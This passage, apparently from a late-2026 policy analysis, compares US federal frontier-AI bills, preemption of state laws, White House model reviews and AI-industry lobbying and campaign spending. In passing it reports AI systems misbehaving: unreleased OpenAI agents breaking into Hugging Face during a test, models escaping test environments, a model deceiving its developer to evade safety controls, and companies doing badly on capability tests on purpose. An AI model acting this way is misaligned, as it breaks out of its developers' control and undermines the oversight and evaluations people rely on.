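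Developers would have to take part in the program, but they could legally release a model that failed the tests, even if it tried to escape oversight in every one. The department would use the results to help write a plan for permanent federal oversight, which it would have to submit to Congress within 360 days. The plan could recommend licensing, certification, a new agency or, for systems that might become superintelligent, nationalisation.

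The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" very broadly, but this matters less because a developer whose model met the definition would have no obligations as a result. The department would use the definition, like the one for "scheming behavior", to decide what to look for. The definition would need to be much narrower if Congress later attached penalties to it.

MIRI regretted that the disclosure rules apply only when a company deploys a model. The government might not learn about a dangerous system while the company is training it or using it internally. This gap looked more serious after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI had not released to the public broke into Hugging Face during a test.

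The two senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. It had moved no further when they asked for a vote a year later. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, decides which bills it considers, and he was one of the main supporters of overriding state AI laws.

### Preemption without federal rules

Supporters of overriding state AI laws had already tried to do so without offering any federal safeguards in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Commerce Committee tried to satisfy this rule by requiring states to comply with the moratorium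 if they wanted money from a federal broadband program.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, but fewer senators opposed preemption than that count suggests. Cruz and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn had been negotiating a shorter version, and when that deal collapsed, Cruz voted to remove the provision. The vote is good evidence that this moratorium had lost its support, but weak evidence of how senators would vote on a federal law that replaced state safeguards with its own.

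Later that year, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December for lack of support. Within days, President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. It used the same broadband program as the Senate's moratorium, but the Commerce Department would now attach the condition. The order also told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' frontier AI laws survived the order, as they had survived both attempts in Congress.

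### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, released a draft that offered federal safety rules in return for preemption. The 269-page text would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, Roll Call reported. Each framework would have to explain how the company judges catastrophic risk, protects the weights of unreleased models and responds to safety incidents. It would also have to cover the risk that a model the company uses internally will get around human oversight.

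The June draft would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that broke these rules. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill makes that amount the minimum, so penalties could be far smaller under the June draft.

The draft made federal testing of AI models voluntary, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, but it required audits. According to DLA Piper, it also borrowed text from an earlier bipartisan bill to give CAISI a director, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, who would oversee evaluations of American and foreign AI systems.

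For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said the overridden laws would include a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. The office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call found no such category in the text, which would simply have preempted them. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards, so enforcement would not have depended entirely on the federal administration.

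Development is hard to separate from deployment. A state law requiring a company to test a model before release, for example, affects how the company develops the model but takes effect only when the company wants to deploy it. Critics argued that the override would in practice reach further than its sponsors said. Brad Carson, who also runs the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

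Another House bill, introduced three weeks after the draft, would require developers of frontier models to report any dangerous capabilities they find, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes it as an updated version of the June draft's Commerce Department provisions. The act kept this core of the draft but dropped the sections on workers, cybersecurity and research.

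*Congress moves at tech pace* (Parshall, 2026) compares the two texts closely. Daniel Parshall, who runs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, supports the act but also provides a useful list of its faults.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those above a revenue threshold | All who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
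| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Commerce Secretary |
| State laws overridden | Laws on developing AI models | Laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The change in the first row closed a loophole for companies that spend billions on research but sell little or nothing. Under the July version, every developer above the computing threshold must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The largest, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, must hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously. Parshall estimates that about five companies would be in this group.

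Developers would have to report a loss of control, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls outside a test designed to provoke this, even if no harm resulted. Parshall thinks any model that breaks out of its test environment has escaped its developer's control, so the company would have three days to tell the government. But the act doesn't define loss of control. A company could argue that it never lost control of a model that got out through a badly configured network, since staff could still have switched it off.

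The standard for stopping a model is much higher, because the Commerce Secretary must find in writing that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, which under the act means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have led to a report, but it might not have justified an order. An order can restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing it requires a new finding. Companies that disobey could be fined up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations are crimes.

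Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the government examine a model but not stop its release. The FRONTIER Act creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the incident reports, but Parshall found no budget for the office and no power to demand documents or issue subpoenas. Verification organisations must refer an imminent danger to the secretary within 72 hours, but only the largest companies have to hire a verification organisation. An official who received an alarming report from a smaller company could have no duty to pass it on.

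Under the act, the secretary's order is also the only way any part of the federal government, including the president, can restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. This looked like a new safeguard in July, but by the autumn the White House was reviewing models itself, and passing the July text could have reduced its influence over them.

Parshall also warned that the preemption clause was not tied to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, perhaps because they forced companies to speak, the clause would still override the state transparency laws, and the public would have neither. AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, raised a similar worry about timing and wanted the state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

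The narrower override still won over some critics. Bullock, who had called the June draft harmful as written, described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". He changed his verdict within weeks, after the sponsors had narrowed the clause he objected to most, which suggests that the clause was behind his opposition. His statement doesn't show how widely people supported the act, because it comes from a collection of praise that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published. He also thought that passing such a bill would be "a pretty heavy lift".

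Other members unveiled a proposal the same week to give the government more direct control by letting it shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

### Reviews by the White House

While Congress debated these bills, the administration set up its own review system. In early June, Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes this as a sharp change because the administration had previously concentrated on removing rules.

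The reviews were officially voluntary. According to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, the government was close to finishing the details at the end of July, but it was still unclear which models counted as frontier models, how a review would work and whether companies could refuse one in practice. A company that depends on the government for contracts or export licences might not feel free to refuse.

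On 29 September, the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with AI companies. The vice president said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors. Annual audits were among the main requirements of the FRONTIER Act, so the White House was asking for something Congress had not enacted.

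Unlike any of the bills, these measures affect models now. But they are weaker than legislation in important ways. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, and an order cannot create new fines for private companies without a law that allows them. A future administration could also use informal pressure to favour some developers over others, and courts could not easily check its decisions without a statutory standard.

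### The Senate talks

Meanwhile, John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was negotiating a separate bill with Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan's account of a Reuters report, their draft would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court.

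The talks were significant because Thune controls the Senate's schedule and Cruz the committee's. No other proposal on frontier safety had such powerful backers. But Reuters relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks, and the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Even a short passage in the final bill could have determined whether the power to block models was useful or almost impossible to use.

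The main disagreement was over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models, while the FRONTIER Act relies on private organisations that the developers hire. Supporters of private testing argue that competing testers can keep up with the technology better than an agency can. But a tester may go easy on a client to keep its business, as financial auditors sometimes have. Because of this risk, the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report on the testers' independence every year. Government experts would not depend on developers for business, but CAISI would need to recruit people whom AI companies can pay much more.

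It is unclear whether the senators' bill would have covered loss of control. Cruz said it dealt with catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which mainly involve people misusing AI. A duty to prevent catastrophic risks could also cover a model that acts on its own, depending on the bill's definition, which nobody outside the talks had seen.

Cruz said in September that his committee might hold a session to consider a bill. He had planned one before the August recess but cancelled it to concentrate on child safety. By early December, Congress had not passed a bill resulting from the talks.

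In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing frontier AI. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says they should guide both legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks. The principles are only an outline, but they may matter more than most because the Democrats' victory puts her in line to lead the committee in January.

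### Three proposals after the election

By the first week of December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy had published the text of their SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

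Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Trahan's revision is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte's name is not on it, although Trahan says they are still talking. The most likely reason is that it drops preemption, which he had spent months trying to get and which was the original bill's main appeal to supporters of light regulation. If so, Trahan's changes produced a text that safety groups prefer but lost her the support of the Republican who had made the first version credible.

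In September, Schiff called for independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that the law should require them at every company, not just those that volunteer. The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as part of a larger package he introduced on 3 December, would go further by requiring a licence for advanced models. Independent organisations would do the checking, and a company could not release a model until the government approved it.

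The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary block a model, but the model goes on sale if the Secretary doesn't act in time. Under a licensing law, it would stay off the market until officials approved it. Licensing protects the public better if the regulator is slow or short of staff, but a slow regulator can also hold up a harmless model for months. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the White House's existing practice into law, which suggests that the "voluntary" reviews had become hard to refuse.

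### The SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. They want strict rules, but the bill's text supports their view on several points. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, which Hawley and Blumenthal's bill did not include, and the Commerce Secretary could block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

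Internal use matters because a company's most capable model is often one it has not released. A rule that applied only at release would come too late if the model had already escaped from a test or employees had already used it to build its successor.

The act would also address that second possibility by letting CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of frontier models, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could cap the computing power a company uses for a new model, for example. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The worry is that AI systems that improve their successors without human involvement could advance faster than anyone can test them.

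CAISI would be allowed but not required to set these limits, so an administration that dislikes regulation could decide not to. The limits would also be hard to enforce. Officials can count computing power fairly easily, but a limit on it would miss improvements that come from better algorithms. To limit growth in capabilities, officials would need to choose tests to measure it, and a company could do badly on purpose or make large gains in areas the tests do not cover.

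Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people or companies, so the victim of an attack like the one in July could seek damages even if none of the developer's employees had intended it. Unlike an emergency order, liability would not depend on the government noticing the danger first. It could give companies a reason to prevent small incidents as well as catastrophes, although the threat of damages is less useful against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

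Most of the act would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. If the act became law in July 2027, companies would not have to follow most of its rules until January 2029, near the end of Trump's term. The government would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. But the bill's premise is that AI may soon improve very quickly, so its concept of a frontier model might be badly out of date by then.

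The sponsors were still asking for advice when they published the outline in November, and Beyer said they were working with the committees that would handle the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Maloy stressed clear rules and "an outside set of eyes", and said the bill left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Other Republicans could use her argument because it defends regulation as a matter of states' rights.

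### The proposals compared

In the first table, "R" and "D" are the numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors or negotiators.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | Effect on state laws | Sponsors | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer takes part in testing | None | 1 R, 1 D | Sent to a Senate committee |
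| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Auditors, and CAISI if the developer agrees | Nobody | Overrides laws on model development for three years | 3 R, 3 D | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Auditors and licensed private organisations | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | 3 R, 3 D | Introduced in the House |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Undecided | The government, subject to a court challenge | Overrides state AI laws | 2 R, 1 D | No published text |
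| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Private organisations | The government | Stronger laws stay in force | Trahan (D), without Obernolte | Published text |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Private organisations | The government, by refusing a licence | Stronger laws stay in force | 1 D | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Stronger laws stay in force | 1 R, 2 D | Discussion draft |

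The proposals also differ in what they would do about loss of control and who would pay when something goes wrong:

| Proposal | Loss of control | Penalties and liability |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The government tests for it, using a broad definition | At least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part |
| Great American AI Act | Developers explain how they manage models that might get around oversight | Up to $1 million a day |
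| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers report it within 72 hours, even if it does no harm | Up to $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order |
| Senate talks | Cruz mentioned only biological and nuclear threats | A duty of care |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI may require human oversight and limit the pace of development | Liability for a model's unintended actions, and civil penalties |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill came first and still gives the government more access to a model's data and weights than the June draft did, so the proposals did not grow steadily stricter. The clearest change is in preemption. In 2025, supporters of preemption offered nothing in return. In the summer of 2026 they offered federal safety rules, and by December the three most detailed proposals had dropped preemption. Members of Congress also paid more attention to what companies do before they release a model.

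The strictest proposals do not have the most powerful supporters. The Senate majority leader took part in talks on a bill that would override state laws, while the three bills that would leave stronger state laws in place had one Republican sponsor among them. The proposals of a few members can change much faster than what 60 senators will accept.

### What became law

Congress enacted neither the safety bills nor the preemption proposals. The moratorium got furthest, passing the House in the budget bill before the Senate removed it. Trump's executive orders are in force as instructions to federal agencies, and state laws remain the only legislation written specifically for frontier AI models.

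The safety bills stalled, as did most AI bills in Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in its comparison of the June draft with state laws that Congress had introduced many AI bills but moved few towards enactment. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list from August, shows that even a bill against using AI to impersonate people for fraud, with a Republican sponsor in each chamber, had only been introduced. Few people would defend such fraud, so a bill's failure to advance is weak evidence that anyone powerful opposed it.

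The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with one month left, and no one had formally introduced the SAFE AI Act, so both bills were probably meant for the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump can veto any bill they pass.

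## Lobbying, lawmakers' statements and timing: did the money change the bills?

None of the safety bills passed, and the AI networks' money could have stopped one or changed its contents. The November election results cannot show whether it did, because the new members only take their seats in January 2027. Better evidence comes from the companies' lobbying, politicians' own accounts, the records of members who received help, and the order in which the spending and the bills changed.

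### Lobbying

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's spending almost doubled, to $2.22 million. Both figures come from a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

In the second quarter, Anthropic spent more on lobbying than the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI came within $50,000 of it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Meta spent more than all three together. It was still the biggest spender among the large technology companies in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

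| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million | – |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.20 million | – |
| Nvidia | – | $1.25 million | – |
| Meta | About $7.0 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |

The first-quarter figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are their half-year totals minus the second quarter. Meta's follows from the 15% fall that Stan reports.

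POGO, a watchdog group, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter. That was 61% more than a year before and 23% more than in the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for April to June. The table's figures for the same companies and months add up to only $4.4 million, possibly because POGO included payments that outside lobbying firms reported separately. Both sources show that lobbying was rising, but their totals should not be combined in one series.

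Companies must report the subjects they lobbied on, but not what they asked for. Stan lists cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement as subjects Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied on, none of which is specific to testing frontier models or keeping them under control. Much of the technology industry's lobbying probably had little to do with either. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports $20 million in lobbying spending by 11 companies and their trade groups in the first quarter, just after some of them lost important court cases.

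Companies may also be lobbying more because they have more bills to follow, even if they don't expect to change any of them. Members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills about AI by October, and about half of them aimed to reduce harm, according to a count that POGO cites. Lobbyists and political experts told the *Financial Times* that the companies faced more political fights and were building a permanent presence in Washington.

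Groups that wanted stronger rules spent at least as much on races as Leading the Future did. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong about campaign money when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO also notes that some companies favour more oversight.

The companies spent far less on lobbying than they or their executives spent on elections. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is about 11 times what it spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026. The Brockmans' $25 million for Leading the Future is also about 11 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in those months. But lobbyists can hand members of Congress the text of a bill, which advertisements cannot do.

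### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is the clearest evidence of what an AI company asked for in private, and a lobbying report would not have revealed its contents.

Like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the draft relied on private evaluators. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

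The two bills differ most in how the government would stop a model. Under either bill, an evaluator that finds a model is about to escape its developer's control and could cause a disaster would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would then let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order after making a written finding. Anthropic's draft would require the department to prove its case in federal court.

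Hashim explains that the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Anthropic's draft was also less strict with evaluators. It would have let them certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire licensed organisations. Developers could have paid their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The Commerce Department could not have corrected this, because the draft gave it no power to set standards for evaluators or decide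 what counts as a safe model.

Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is similar, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

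There is a reasonable case for a court test, since an official who could halt a model alone might use that power to punish a company for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the administration targeted it. A judge would be a check on such an official, but the check would also apply when the danger was real and the department had little time to prove it.

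Hashim is otherwise harshly critical of the draft, but prefers it to the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that break out of containment and automated AI research. The draft therefore addressed some causes of loss of control more fully, but made it harder for the government to respond once a model had become dangerous.

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the criticism put Anthropic on the defensive. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained proposals the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, then said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

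The draft is a good test of Anthropic's motives because its duties would have applied to Anthropic. In July the company said governments should ultimately be able to slow or block dangerous models, but three months later it proposed a power that officials would have found very hard to use. Anthropic may have been acting in its own interest, or it may have thought only a modest bill could pass a Republican Congress.

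The December proposals went in the opposite direction from Anthropic's draft, which suggests that the company's money did not give it control over the wording of bills. None of them would override stronger state laws. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to persuade the government to allow a release, whereas Anthropic wanted the government to have to persuade a court to stop one. Even Alex Bores, on whom Public First had spent $13.2 million, was among the critics Hashim cites. But Democrats wrote most of the December proposals, and Anthropic's lobbying could have had more influence on the Senate talks, whose participants have published no text.

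In November, Amodei asked for a much stricter law. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. It also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

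Anthropic had answered that charge in February by saying that good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Its answer is more convincing for the November plan than for the October draft, since a compulsory wait would hurt the leading companies most. But large companies can afford inspections more easily than new competitors can. The SAFE AI Act shares several elements with Amodei's plan, but this doesn't show that either influenced the other, since both could have been responses to the summer's incidents.

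### What politicians and donors said

No member of Congress or congressional aide appears to have said publicly that AI money deterred them from backing a safety bill. This is weak evidence that nobody was deterred, because few politicians would admit it. If ten members had dropped the subject out of fear, and each had a 5% chance of saying so, there would still be a 60% chance that none of them had said so.

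The sponsors also do not seem to have said that safety-aligned money emboldened them. Trahan said Anthropic's Mythos model had led her to support the June draft. Politicians have reason to leave donors out of such explanations, but hers is plausible given what Mythos could do.

Bores, the politician with the most direct experience of an attack, told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as Bot Mutiny reports. He has an interest in believing this, because it gives his defeat a purpose. His supporters also outspent his attackers in that race, so his experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a member nobody defended.

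Micah Lasher, who beat him, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Leading the Future would want its attack to discourage other politicians from taking that position. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act before the race, and he represents a safe Democratic district where supporting regulation carries little risk.

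Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate in Michigan's close Senate race, is a better example. In October, he called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI systems that improve themselves, and described the subject as "the existential crisis of our time". A conservative AI group spent just over $1 million to help his Republican opponent, who lost. El-Sayed's statement doesn't prove that other candidates were unafraid, but it is hard to reconcile with a threat strong enough to silence every candidate in a competitive race.

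Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico in early October that AI money in politics was "clearly not working". Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated this as an admission of failure. Altman spoke a month before the election, so he could not have been judging its results. He may have meant that the money had not made AI more popular or had not produced a federal law, both of which were true.

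Altman also had reasons to distance himself from the spending. OpenAI's staff had objected to Greg Brockman's donations, and Brockman had just abandoned his second $25 million gift. Altman's remark is good evidence that the donations had become an embarrassment for OpenAI, but it does little to show that they had no effect on Congress, because he would not necessarily know which bills members had decided not to write.

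According to ИноСМИ's Russian translation of the same interview, *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents in which its models got out of control. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control to the government within 72 hours.

Other donors also had doubts. Hashim and Irwin report that Jay Carney, who works for the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving money to Leading the Future. Dayen (2026) argues in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that even the industry's richest donors were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped.

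If Dayen is right, a member of Congress now has much less reason to fear that a network will support her opponent, because the support would embarrass him. She could still fear attack advertisements, which need not mention AI or come from a group whose name voters recognise.

### Members with and without AI money

If the money influenced members of Congress, those backed by Public First should have sponsored more safety bills than similar members, and those backed by Leading the Future should have sponsored fewer. Two sponsors had support from the networks, one from each side.

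Public First's Republican arm supported Celeste Maloy of Utah, who later co-wrote the SAFE AI Act. Leading the Future's network spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had already sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The Kill Switch Act would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

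Hashim and Irwin see the spending on Moran as a sign that Leading the Future had strayed from its mission. The network may have liked his views on preemption or wanted another ally in a safe seat. Either way, it did not automatically oppose members for sponsoring a strict safety bill.

Newsweek's AI scorecard rates each member of Congress from one (AI sceptic) to five (AI booster). On data centers, Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Rouhandeh. Pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, so more of their money went to the party that already agreed with them.

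Within the parties, the pattern is less clear. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat who received more than $1 million from pro-AI groups, scored 3.4 overall, slightly on the booster side. Jon Husted of Ohio was the top target of AI-skeptic groups, although his score of 3.2 on data centers made him more skeptical than the average Republican. His close race explains the attacks better than his record does.

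Rouhandeh's figures seem to leave out some candidates. He calls Torres the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from these groups, but Think Big spent more than that on each of two Illinois Democrats. The scorecard also dates from September 2026, after the networks had done most of their primary spending, so checking whether anyone had changed position would require a score from before August 2025.

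Even a strong correlation between money and sponsorship could be misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 members favour AI safeguards and 200 do not, and that 20% of the first group and 2% of the second will sponsor a safety bill. A network gives money to 40 of the members who favour safeguards, and the money changes nobody's mind.

| | Members | Sponsors | Share who sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
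| Received money | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Received no money | 360 | 36 | 10% |

Members with the network's money are twice as likely to sponsor a bill, although the money had no effect.

If the threat of attack deterred lawmakers, the bills' sponsors should mostly be members with little to lose from one. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who introduced the first evaluation bill, fit this pattern, since neither faced an election in 2026. But this is weak evidence, because only about a third of senators were on the ballot, so there was a more than 40% chance that neither of two randomly chosen senators would face an election. Safe seats are also so common in the House that a list of sponsors from safe districts would be unsurprising even without deterrence.

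Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, was retiring, so a super PAC could not have threatened his re-election. He rejected Trump's description of AI risk as a "hoax", but still told Roll Call that regulation should begin with the industry regulating itself. His caution suggests that at least some Republican reluctance to regulate AI came from conviction rather than fear of the super PAC networks.

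### When the bills changed

The proposals became stricter mainly from July 2026 onwards, after Leading the Future had done most of its spending.

| Period | AI networks | Other events | Bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 2025 | Leading the Future launches and names Bores as its first target | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce their evaluation bill |
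| January–June 2026 | Both networks spend heavily on primaries, and Bores loses | Anthropic's Mythos finds thousands of software vulnerabilities | The June draft combines safety rules with broad preemption |
| July 2026 | Anthropic announces its second $20 million | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | The FRONTIER Act adds an emergency power and narrows preemption |
| August–September 2026 | Leading the Future receives no new donations | More break-ins come to light, and AI company insiders warn of disaster | Senators discuss a power to block models |
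| October 2026 | Leading the Future spends late in South Carolina | The White House's Super Intelligence Force meets | Anthropic circulates its draft |
| November–December 2026 | Leading the Future has just over $20 million left | Democrats win both chambers | Three strict proposals leave stronger state laws in force |

The weeks after Bores's defeat on 23 June are the best period in which to look for signs that super PAC spending deterred lawmakers. All six members who had released the June draft put their names to the FRONTIER Act a month later. The Act dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers but added a government power to halt models, and on balance it was stricter than the draft.

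This is evidence against deterrence, but weaker than it first seems. The FRONTIER Act still offered preemption, which Leading the Future wanted, so its sponsors had less to fear than a member who proposed strict rules and left every state law in place. A bill without preemption from the same month would be a better test, but if members were too frightened to write one, there would be no record of that.

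Public First could argue that its money made the sponsors bolder. The timing is compatible with this, since the group had just spent more defending Bores than his opponents had spent attacking him. But the sponsors could also have drawn the opposite lesson, because Bores still lost. No statement from the six sponsors shows which lesson they drew.

Events from July onwards provide a simpler explanation for the later proposals. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other companies' models also entered outside systems, and current and former staff at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that AI might kill everyone. Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act dates from when AI safety was much less prominent in politics. By October he considered the act's standards a minimum, and Anthropic's draft looked weak because expectations had risen.

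The incidents also fit the contents of the later bills. The SAFE AI Act would regulate models that companies use internally and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions. Both provisions address what happened at Hugging Face, where an unreleased model caused the damage. Neither has an obvious connection to a campaign that attacked Bores over ICE and praised other candidates for supporting local jobs.

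The incidents alarmed members in September, but they cannot fully explain the move away from preemption, because three prominent proposals without it appeared only after the election. Democrats then expected to control both chambers and had less need to offer Republicans preemption in exchange for votes. The clearest example is Trahan's revised bill, which kept the FRONTIER Act's name but dropped preemption and no longer had Jay Obernolte's support. The campaign money could have caused this change only by helping Democrats win, and there is no sign that it did.

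Leading the Future's money may still have slowed the move towards stricter bills, but the proposals became stricter anyway, so any such effect was smaller than the combined effect of the incidents and the election.

### President Trump and the Republican leaders

The bills also needed floor time, which Republican leaders controlled. In mid-September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", Roll Call reported. He also warned that a moratorium on AI development would cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

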